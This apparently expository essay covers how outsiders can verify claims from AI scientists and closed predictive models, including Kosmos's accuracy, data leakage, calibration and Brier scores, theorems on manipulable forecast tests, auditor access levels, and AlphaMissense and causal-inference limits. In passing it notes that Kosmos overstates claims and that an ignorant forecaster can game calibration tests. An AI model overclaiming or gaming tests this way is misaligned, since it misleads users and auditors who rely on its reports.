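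*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that automated checkers with access to logs caught nearly all the failed runs that researchers had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. The same review reports that human referees find only a quarter to a third of planted errors. Automated checkers also raise false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 20 pieces of code that were correct. Follow-up tests found a difference from the reference program in two, found none in nine, and could not be run on the other nine.

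The automated system in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrote 166 machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each. The researchers published all of them, including weak papers and negative results, with the code, logs and raw outputs. Volunteer reviewers checked 140 of the papers against these files and reported integrity problems, such as unverifiable results or invented citations, in 39. The volunteers didn't also judge the papers without the files, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have missed that way.

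### How accurate Kosmos was

Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. It links every statement in its reports to a piece of code or a published source. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) measured its accuracy by giving expert scientists 102 statements from three reports without those links. The experts had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

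Reviewers upheld 79.4% of the statements overall. They upheld 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of syntheses, which interpret the two together. These percentages are consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 syntheses, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Part of the difference may come from errors adding up. If a synthesis rests on one analysis and one published claim, with the accuracies above, the chance that both are right is about 70% (0.855 × 0.821). Even then, the interpretation can be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noticed that it makes claims that are too strong.

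In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 main substances matched the human researchers' almost perfectly. It then ruled out one explanation for the changes, that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. The data couldn't show whether this was happening, because they recorded the amount of each substance, not how fast the brain was producing it.

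The 85.5% figure also doesn't measure hidden attempts. An average run includes about 200 separate analyses and literature searches, while a report draws on roughly 24 to 36 of them, assuming none is counted twice. Many of the others may have been ordinary preparatory steps. People can also make selections. Readers know only from Mitchener and colleagues' disclosure that, for one discovery, the team ran Kosmos for 35 rounds, preferred its account from after round 8, and rewrote the titles and summaries before it produced the final report.

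The team also tested two of the discoveries on independent datasets, which is the right remedy. The new data supported the claims in nearly every run. However, the company's own analysis agent ran the tests and was given the claim it was testing, so a check by outsiders would be stronger.

The form of the record also affects how well auditors find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which introduces a rival to Kosmos, describes a contest in which AI auditors looked for planted errors. They did worse with Kosmos's notebooks and transcripts than with DiscoveryAgent's more structured records. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the result is plausible, since an auditor can overlook an error in a complete log that is hard to search.

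### Test answers in the training data

Many AI-generated findings are prediction rules with an accuracy figure, such as "this program detects the disease in 72% of scans". The figure should come from test cases that were not used to build the rule. Leakage, which is often accidental, occurs when information from the test cases is used to build the rule.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, and 300 of them also appear in the training data because some patients' files were duplicated. The program remembers those 300 and gets them all right, but it gets only 60% of the other 700 right. It scores 300 + 420 = 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. A program that is right about 72% of new patients would get the same score, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart. But the first program will be right about only 60% of new patients.

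Leakage can also occur when a program that predicts pneumonia is given patient files showing that a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics. It can happen too if an analyst uses data from all the patients to decide which measurements look promising before setting some patients aside for the test.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in many fields. It affected 11 of 58 papers in a software engineering review, 48 of 71 in one from clinical epidemiology and all 17 in one from satellite imaging. These figures don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the survey gathered reviews that had found it.

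Luo and colleagues could recognise an impossible score because they had set the highest achievable score themselves. Ordinary readers have no such limit to compare with, but they can look for duplicates if they have the data, and for steps done in the wrong order if they have the code. If the model is closed, a public test set may also have been part of its training data. A list of that data would help readers check. Without one, the developer can publish predictions for cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and outsiders can score them later.

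### Checking a learned rule with less data

About 1,000 fresh, random cases with known answers are enough to estimate a rule's accuracy to within three percentage points, however complicated the rule is. Checking a claim that no other rule of the same kind would do noticeably better is much harder, because the claim covers every rule of that kind.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalizing this question in 2021. They adapted interactive proofs to learned rules. The checker must accept a rule that is close to the best of its kind and, whatever the prover does, almost never accept one that isn't.

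A prover can help with checking, as in this example of a blood test. Suppose a closed model recommends calling patients ill if their level of some substance is above 4, and this is wrong for 10% of patients. To show that no other cutoff does better, the developer identifies two groups that each make up 10% of all patients. Patients in the first group are ill with levels between 4 and 5, and those in the second are healthy with levels between 7 and 8. Any cutoff of 5 or more misses the first group, and any cutoff of 7 or less wrongly flags the second. Every cutoff makes at least one of these errors, so none is wrong for less than 10% of patients. The checker only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups from a fresh sample.

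Checking a rule instead of learning it saves little data when the rule has a single cutoff, because the best cutoff is easy to find anyway. The saving grows when a rule has many parts. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for a family of rules with d separate cutoffs, the data needed for learning grows in proportion to d, while the data needed for checking grows roughly with the square root of d. For 10,000 cutoffs, ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 for learning and 100 for checking. Checking needs less data because the checker only has to test whether the prover's description of the whole population fits a random sample, whereas the learner has to study every part of the population.

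For another family of rules, checking provably takes nearly as much data as learning under any protocol. In a third case, the checker can use a simpler kind of data than the prover. Random cases with their answers are enough for the checker, while the prover has to choose particular cases and obtain their answers.

None of these protocols requires the checker to see how the prover found the rule. But they apply to families of rules far simpler than a large neural network, and the developer must supply the extra evidence. For most published predictors, outsiders can check the accuracy on new cases but not whether a better rule exists.

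### Publishing the argument in pieces

Even when the evidence is available, readers have to work out which parts of it support which claims. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them much easier to check. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This is a diagram whose nodes include claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links show which of them support or contradict each other. The idea comes from a planning tool for Lean, a proof assistant. The tool breaks a long proof into small statements that different people can work on.

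In a blueprint for the pear study, the claim that pears prevent headaches might rest on the survey result and on the assumption that people remember their meals correctly. A reviewer who doubts that assumption could attach an objection to it, and the author would have to answer it there. Ma's prototype also warns about some faults automatically, such as a claim that its author has marked as supported without linking any evidence to it.

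The author does this work once, which should save every later reader time. Ma acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it does, and that people can invent a convincing blueprint just as they can a convincing paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some early evidence for a related design in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. Their system links each claim to its sources, code and experiments as the research proceeds. In their own audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims didn't match what they cited, and three other systems did worse in every comparison.

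A blueprint shows the argument its author chose to make. A model that tested 100 foods could publish a clear and accurate blueprint about pears and leave out the other 99, so finding hidden attempts requires a log of everything the model ran. Human researchers often fail to provide even their data and code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested these for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

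To check most findings drawn from data, outsiders need the process record more than the weights. With the weights, they could rerun the model, but they would get new attempts, not the ones behind the published result. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries. A developer can release the record without releasing the model, but readers then have to trust that the record is complete. Tang and colleagues made omissions harder by streaming their system's work live and having it post files to a public repository as it worked.

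## Probabilities

Even a complete log of a model's work wouldn't show whether a probability it published was right. Suppose a model forecasts a 12% chance that a drug will harm the liver. If the drug goes on sale and does harm the liver, that counts somewhat against the forecast, because the outcome was 2.5 times as likely under a forecast of 30%. If the drug turns out to be safe, that favours 12% over 30%, but only by a ratio of 88 to 70. Either outcome is weak evidence, so checkers have to judge many probabilities together.

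### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 12% of the drugs given a 12% chance of harming the liver should harm it. To check this, a reader groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts the outcomes in each group.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that predicted the average rate of liver damage for every new drug would be calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't distinguish one drug from another.

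The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, giving the first 0 and the second 0.25. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the score combines how far each group's frequency is from that probability with how mixed the outcomes are within each group. The second forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from mixed outcomes.

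The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and considers announcing some other number, r. The score the forecaster should expect is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true and a forecaster announces a probability r, the expected squared error is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest, at 0.21, when r is 0.7. Announcing 50% or 90% raises it to 0.25, and announcing 100% raises it to 0.30. Scoring by the absolute error instead would reward exaggeration, because the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest when the forecaster claims to be certain.

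A forecaster can get a low Brier score without being able to tell which cases are more likely. If an event happens 1% of the time, always forecasting 1% gives a score of about 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. Checkers therefore compare the forecaster's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the base rate on the same cases. The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the base-rate score. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the base rate, and negative for worse ones.

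### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a model gives many events a 70% chance, and they actually happen 80% of the time. For a claimed rate p and a true rate q, the number of cases a checker needs is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the error. To tell 70% from 80%, the formula gives about 150 cases. To tell 12% from 30%, about 32 drugs would be enough, as long as the model had given each of them a probability of 12%.

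Checking a probability takes far more outcomes when the event is rare. If a model claims that a side effect occurs in 0.1% of patients and the true rate is 0.2%, a checker needs about 9,900 patients. Even then, the checker has to distinguish about 10 cases from about 20. Some events also have few chances to occur. If a model puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1% and the true risk is 2%, then with one outcome a year the check would take about 980 years.

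Other forecasts take too long to check to be useful. By the time a prediction of five-year survival can be checked, the developer may have replaced the model. Checkers can get more cases by pooling forecasts about different things, but errors may cancel out if the model is too confident about one kind of drug and too cautious about another. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and forecasts for 1,000 towns in the path of one storm are not. The developer also has to publish every forecast before the outcome is known, because leaving out failures would distort the count just as unreported analyses do.

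### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing can sometimes pass a test by choosing forecasts strategically. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a weak test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by forecasting a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the share of rainy days and 0% whenever it is above.

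A forecaster says there is a 50% chance of rain on the first day. If it rains, the forecasts are half a day of rain too low in total, and the forecaster says 100% next. If it rains again, the total error stays the same, and if it doesn't, the forecasts become half a day too high and the forecaster says 0% next. The total error never exceeds half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather was.

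A calibration test would catch this trick, because it might rain on only half of the days given a 100% chance of rain. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass a calibration test, if allowed to choose some forecasts at random. Without randomness, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

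Hart (2015) outlines a short proof that a forecaster who randomises can make nearly calibrated forecasts whatever the weather. The proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Forecasts come from a fixed list, such as whole percentages, and the game lasts a fixed number of days, so each side has finitely many strategies. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could make nearly calibrated forecasts by announcing the odds it implied for each day. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, a player who can do well after learning the opponent's strategy can do equally well without learning it. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that works against any weather, even if the rainmaker knows that strategy, as long as the rainmaker doesn't see each day's random choice before deciding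 on the weather.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, applied the same reasoning to tests in general. If someone who knows the true probabilities would pass a test, someone who knows nothing can pass it too, on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no time limit, under four conditions:

- the forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise;
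- the forecaster sees past outcomes before making each new forecast;
- the test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, whatever process produces the outcomes;
- the test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts already made.

If an informed forecaster passes such a test at least 95% of the time, an ignorant one can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, however much data the tester collects. *Many inspections are manipulable* reaches a similar conclusion for tests that judge an infinite record, as long as a true expert always passes and the test belongs to a mathematical class broad enough to cover practically any rule someone would write down.

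These theorems don't show that developers cheat, but a company could innocently get some of the same benefit by rescaling its model's probabilities after each batch of outcomes. Rescaling would improve the forecasts' calibration without teaching the model to tell one case from another.

### Tests that ignorance can fail

Testers can avoid these results by dropping one of the conditions. The simplest way is to require skill as well as calibration. An ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a better score than the base rate, because nobody can when the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin. Such a test would also reject an honest expert forecasting coin tosses, which breaks the third condition. For most published models this is a minor drawback, since readers have little use for one that can't beat the base rate.

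A tester can also ask for 1,000 forecasts before any outcomes are known. The strategies above use yesterday's outcome to choose today's forecast, so they no longer work. All 1,000 events might happen, or none might, and no method of choosing the forecasts, even a random one, has more than an even chance of being calibrated in both cases. But honest forecasters may also fail this test when events are linked, as when a recession causes many borrowers to default at once.

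Olszewski and Sandroni credit Dekel and Feinberg (2006) with a more ambitious approach, in which the expert starts by handing over a complete theory that gives a forecast for every day after every possible history. The tester uses the theory to work out a small set of endless outcome sequences that, according to the theory, will almost certainly include the real one. An informed expert's set does include it. An ignorant expert has to guess, and each set is so small that any guess fails for nearly all the processes that might be producing the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni later built such a test without Dekel and Feinberg's extra assumption about infinite sets.

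This test can't have a fixed deadline, because Sandroni's argument also applies to complete theories once the number of days is fixed. The expert must also supply a complete theory, which for 30 days of rain or no rain contains more than a billion forecasts. The developer of a closed model usually publishes only the forecasts based on what actually happened, though someone who could run the model could ask for the others.

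A tester can compare two forecasters without a complete theory by multiplying together the probabilities each one gave to the outcomes that occurred. If one forecaster gives the true probabilities, the chance that the other's product ever becomes 20 times as large is at most 1 in 20, whatever the other forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening each day, and an informed forecaster always gives 90% while an ignorant one always gives 50%. If the event happens on nine of ten days, the ignorant forecaster's product is about a fortieth of the informed one's.

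This guarantee requires one of the two forecasters to know the true probabilities. Both must also commit to their forecasts before seeing each other's, so that the uninformed one can't copy. If neither knows the true probabilities, the comparison shows only who did better on those cases, which is often what a user wants to know. A tester without a second expert can use their own forecasts, but the test has little power if those forecasts soon become as good as an expert's.

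Computing power is another limit. The minimax argument proves that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that works, but it doesn't give a practical way to find that strategy.

### What a tester gains from access

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put limits on computing into the definition of a good predictor. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files that contain either what really happened or a simulated outcome. If the program gave a patient an 80% chance, the simulated patient survives with probability 80%. The board then applies some test, A, that outputs 0 or 1. The program is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a chosen family,

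|P(A = 1 with real outcomes) − P(A = 1 with simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, none of the tests can tell the program's imaginary patients from real ones.

Suppose half the patients are men, and the program gives everyone a 20% risk of some illness. If 30% of the men and 10% of the women become ill, the program is calibrated overall but wrong for each sex. A test that outputs 1 only for men who become ill can detect this error, because it outputs 1 for 15% of the real cases but only 10% of cases whose outcomes are simulated from the program's predictions.

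Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Each level includes the ones above it in this table:

| Access | What the board receives | A question it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | patient files with outcomes | Do men become ill as often as in the simulation? |
| Samples | the prediction for each of those patients | Of the men given a 30% risk, do 30% become ill? |
| Queries | predictions for any patient the board describes | Does the prediction change if one detail in the file changes? |
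| Code | the program itself | Does the program contain a special rule for certain patients? |

Seeing the predictions already helps. Suppose the program gives half the men a 10% risk and the other half 30%, but the true risks are reversed. The average for men is right, so a board that only compares men's outcomes will find nothing wrong. A board that has the predictions can find that only 10% of the men given a 30% risk became ill. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the first level is closely equivalent to having the right average in each of many groups, and passing the second to being calibrated within each group.

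They also prove that someone can always build a fairly small program that passes the tests at these two levels. Its size depends on how complicated the tests are and how small ε is, but not on how complicated the illness is. A program can therefore pass simple tests while being only slightly more complicated than the tests themselves.

Queries can make testing much more powerful, because the board can use some of the program's answers to check others. The proof uses a counting problem. Suppose the program predicts facts about a network of acquaintances that depend on how many groups of four people all know one another. The board can count these groups by counting the groups of three who all know one another among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by four. If it has already checked the program's answers about groups of three, it can use them to check the answers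 about groups of four, then move on to groups of five. Each step is quick for the board, but under a plausible assumption about how hard such counting is, the program has to do nearly all the work of counting the largest groups to pass.

Dwork and colleagues regard this theorem as the first scientific grounds for arguing that people who audit risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, need at least the right to query the system. The theorem supports that argument only partly. It shows that queries matter greatly for some predictors, which the researchers constructed for the purpose, but not how much an auditor of an ordinary medical score would miss without them.

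Even full access to the code can't guarantee that a predictor is right. Suppose it is already determined which patients will survive, but this can't feasibly be calculated from their files. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance would then pass every feasible test at all four levels, although the true probability for each patient is 0% or 100%. In the terms used earlier, its predictions are "not yet refuted". A new blood test might distinguish the patients who will survive from those who won't, and the same program would then fail.

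### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check from outside because outcomes arrive within days or weeks, and public agencies record them no matter who made the forecast. In August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began the AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. For each place, ECMWF divides past weather into five equally common bands, for example from coldest to warmest. Teams give a probability for each band, and someone who knew only the local climate would give 20% to each.

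ECMWF's *Evaluation System* describes a skill score that resembles the Brier version but gives partial credit for near misses. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest band upwards, then compares the running totals with the outcome. Suppose a team gives the bands 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The running totals are 10%, 25%, 45%, 70% and 100%. If the week falls in the warmest band, the first four totals should have been zero, and their squared errors add up to 0.765. The climate forecast's squared errors add up to 1.2, so the team's skill is 1 − 0.765/1.2, or about 0.36. If the week falls in the coldest band, the skill is about −0.47.

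*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered forecasts under 74 model names in the first six months of the competition. Only five models beat the climate forecast at both three and four weeks ahead between September and November 2025, and seven did between December and February. A model called MicroDuet came first at both ranges in both periods. With so many entries, a model could easily win one ranking by luck, but four first places are harder to explain that way. MicroDuet uses AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts instead of replacing them.

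Talib and colleagues ranked some models without any description from the developers of how the models worked. The organisers needed only the forecasts, submitted before the outcomes were known. At first they kept the forecasts private until the end of each 13-week period. ECMWF has since decided to release future forecasts as soon as submissions close, which will let outsiders see each one before the weather occurs.

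Hurricane forecasters have a longer tradition of public scoring. They score a predicted track, which is a series of positions rather than a probability, by its distance from the storm's actual path. In their *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) for the US National Hurricane Center, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues compare the Center's official forecasts with several models for the same storms and times. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The comparison excludes the season's first two storms because the model was not yet available. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model also outperformed the official forecasts and all other public guidance in the 2026 season up to 6 September.

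A model that scores well on one kind of forecast may score poorly on another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted the tracks of 2025 hurricanes better than its physics-based model did, but showed essentially no skill at predicting their strength.

The Center's human forecasters also publish probabilities that a tropical cyclone will form, and Cangialosi and colleagues check these for calibration. They count 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were mostly well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than the 70–90% forecasts implied. The seven-day forecasts of 10–30% were too low. The 664 forecasts provide much less evidence than 664 independent cases would, because the Center updates them every six hours and only 13 tropical storms formed that season.

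### AlphaMissense

Geneticists wait much longer to learn whether a forecast was right. A missense variant is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some of these variants are pathogenic, meaning they cause disease, and others are benign. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model, gives each variant a score from 0 to 1. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the model had classified 89% of all 71 million possible missense variants as likely pathogenic or likely benign, while human experts had confirmed only 0.1%. Google DeepMind published the predictions but withheld the trained weights.

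EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense* presents the model's scores as calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 suggests that about 8 in 10 variants with that score are pathogenic. The developers labelled variants "likely pathogenic" from 0.564 upwards, a cut-off they chose so that 90% of the variants in that class would be correctly labelled.

Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, tested AlphaMissense using only its published scores. They took variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their verdicts. For each score, they estimated what proportion of variants with similar scores were pathogenic, assuming a base rate of 4.4% among all variants. They then converted these estimates into the levels of evidence that genetic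 laboratories use. A score of 0.564 didn't reach even the weakest level, "Supporting", which began at 0.792. "Moderate" began at 0.906 and "Strong" at 0.990. With these stricter cut-offs, AlphaMissense was useful, but at best modestly better than older tools.

The base rate probably explains part of the gap. If a model's flags are right 90% of the time when half the variants are pathogenic, they will be right only about 29% of the time when 4.4% are. The 90% figure is also an average over all variants above the cut-off, and those scoring just above it are less likely to be pathogenic than those scoring near 1.

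Outside evaluations generally find that the scores contain real information:

- Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, compared the model and 38 other predictors with laboratory measurements of what variants do to proteins. AlphaMissense agreed with the measurements better than earlier predictors did.
- *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* includes 1,576 variants that clinical evidence had marked as pathogenic. AlphaMissense agreed on 86% of them. It also agreed on 72% of 184 benign variants.
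- *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* looks at 61 variants that affect a receptor on muscle cells. The model got 64% right, but called 9 of the 19 harmless ones pathogenic. With so few harmless variants, the true share of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 68%.

The differences between these results suggest that one cut-off doesn't suit every gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* finds that AlphaMissense works well with cut-offs near 0.7 for a gene involved in breast cancer. In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) estimated base rates for 648 genes, which ranged from almost 0% to 32%. They also calibrated AlphaMissense separately for 98 genes. Separate calibration did better than general calibration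 for 47 genes, worse for 34 and the same for 17, a difference that could be due to chance. It improved two other predictors more clearly. Only about 3% of disease-related genes have enough variants with known effects to be calibrated this way. For the rest, Chen and colleagues pooled parts of different proteins that had similar scores.

The laboratory classifications in ClinVar can be wrong too, so these tests partly measure a model's agreement with the laboratories rather than its accuracy. They may also overstate AlphaMissense's performance, because its developers used ClinVar data to rescale its scores. Laboratory experiments, or variants that geneticists classified only after the scores came out, provide a cleaner test.

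How many scores a developer publishes can matter more than whether it releases the model's weights. Bergquist and colleagues could not reliably calibrate another predictor, EVE, because its published scores covered only some genes and left out about half of the benign variants in their data. AlphaMissense's table covers every possible single amino acid change in human proteins, so anyone can look up the model's score for any of these changes. This is equivalent to query access in Dwork and colleagues' scheme. The table doesn't cover proteins with two changes at once, and outsiders can't get the original model's scores for them without its weights.

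## Causal claims

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated without showing what caused the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a 12% chance of liver damage for patients who start a new drug, and 12% of them develop it. Some of them might have developed it without the drug. Whether the drug harms the liver depends on what would have happened to the same patients if they hadn't taken it. No record of outcomes contains that, because each patient either took the drug or didn't.

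A drug's effect on one patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug and the outcome without it, and doctors can observe only one of these. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, stress that this remains true after the treatment is over. Taking the patient off the drug gives a second outcome, but at a later date, when the illness may have changed.

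### Two accounts that fit the same records

Before considering the sample size, a checker can ask whether even unlimited data of the same kind would be enough to determine the causal quantity. Statisticians call this question identification.

Suppose a closed model receives records of two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Both are 1 in 40% of the records, both are 0 in another 40%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 10%. The model outputs the claim that X causes Y. The claim could be right, because these records would result if a coin toss set X and Y then copied X 80% of the time. But the same records would result if the coin toss set Y and X then copied Y 80% of the time.

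The difference between the two accounts appears when someone sets X by hand. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines X as a cause of Y if forcing X to take different values changes the probabilities for Y. Setting X to 1 makes Y occur 80% of the time if Y copies X, but if X copies Y, the coin toss is unaffected and Y still occurs 50% of the time. A million more observational records wouldn't show which account is right, whereas about 20 cases in which someone had set X to 1 would usually be enough to tell 80% from 50%.

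X and Y may also be correlated because something else affects both, which researchers call confounding. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the obvious explanation, since large countries have more of both. The way people collect data can also create a correlation. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with good batteries are more likely to have broken starters, although battery and starter faults don't affect each other.

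For quantities such as altitude and temperature, the shape of the data sometimes indicates which one causes the other. If temperature equals a function of altitude plus random noise unrelated to altitude, then altitude usually can't be written as a function of temperature plus noise unrelated to temperature. Mooij and colleagues tested several methods on 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction was already known. One of the best, which relies on this asymmetry, was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. No such method could work for X and Y, because swapping them leaves the records unchanged.

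*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the observed frequencies of a set of variables never determine the results of every intervention on them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a related theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which covers almost all causal models and also applies to questions about what would have happened otherwise. Even a more capable AI model can't overcome these limits by analysing the same records better.

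An analysis of observational records can add assumptions, which may be enough to answer a particular causal question. For example, if land area is the only thing that affects both the number of storks and the number of births in a country, comparing countries of the same size will show whether storks affect births. Someone checking this analysis can rerun the arithmetic in minutes, but also has to judge whether land area is the only common cause, which the records don't show.

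### What a randomised trial leaves open

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Suppose 50% of patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. The average effect is 20 percentage points, and a large enough trial establishes this whatever else affects recovery.

But the trial doesn't establish how many patients the drug helps. Some patients recover only if they take it (the drug helps them), some recover only if they don't (it harms them), some recover either way, and some don't recover at all. Write h for the share helped, d for the share harmed and b for the share who recover either way. Then

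h + b = 50% and d + b = 30%,

so h − d = 20%. Since d can't be negative, h is at least 20%. Since b can't be negative, h is at most 50%. Both extremes are possible:

| Patients who recover | If the drug helps as few as possible | If it helps as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| only with the drug | 20% | 50% |
| only without the drug | 0% | 30% |
| either way | 30% | 0% |
| neither way | 50% | 20% |

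Either column would produce a trial in which 50% recover with the drug and 30% without. If a share p recovers with the drug and q without it, the share helped lies between the larger of 0 and p − q and the smaller of p and 1 − q. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive this range and show that trial results alone can't narrow it. A trial with a million patients would give the same range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the ends of such ranges occur only in extreme cases, so the true share is probably somewhere inside the range. If a closed model produced the claim that this drug helps 40% of patients, the trial could neither confirm nor refute it.

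Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them carry a gene, and 80% of the carriers recover with the drug and 20% without it. Among the others, 20% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%. But the drug must help at least 60% of the carriers, who make up 30% of all patients, so the range for the share of patients it helps shrinks to between 30% and 50%. It must also harm at least 20% of the people without the gene, and their doctors would do better not to prescribe it.

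Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, get further by adding a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. In their invented example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive a deadly disease with the drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% of both takers and avoiders survive. The surviving avoiders therefore make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. Since only 21% of men would survive untreated, none of the takers would have survived without the drug. Likewise, the surviving takers make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men, the same share that would survive with treatment, so none of the avoiders would have survived with the drug. The drug therefore helps the 49% who took it and survived, and would have killed the 21% who survived without it. For women, almost identical trial results and a different survey imply that the drug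 helps 28% and harms nobody.

The calculation is correct, but it requires the men in the survey to be like those in the trial, and each man to fare the same whether he chooses the drug or a trial assigns it to him. Dawid and Senn reply that these conditions will almost never hold in practice, and call the approach "dangerously misguided" as a guide to treatment. They point out that if doctors can't tell which men the drug would harm, no rule saves more than treating all of them, which saves 49%. The average effect is therefore enough to make that decision. But Mueller and Pearl have a good answer about research. Someone who knows that a drug kills a fifth of men has a strong reason to look for a way to recognise them, because with a perfect test 70% of the men would survive.

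### Rentosertib

Even the average effect can take years to measure. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and has no known cause. Phase 3 trials are large trials that companies run before they apply for approval.

The company used AI both to choose what the drug should act on and to design it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and the text of papers and grant applications. The developers had tested its methods by training them on data from before a certain date and checking whether they predicted which targets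 drug companies took up later. For fibrosis, the program ranked TNIK first. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that regulates other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested some of them, found that the early ones broke down too quickly in liver samples, and improved them. All this took about 18 months.

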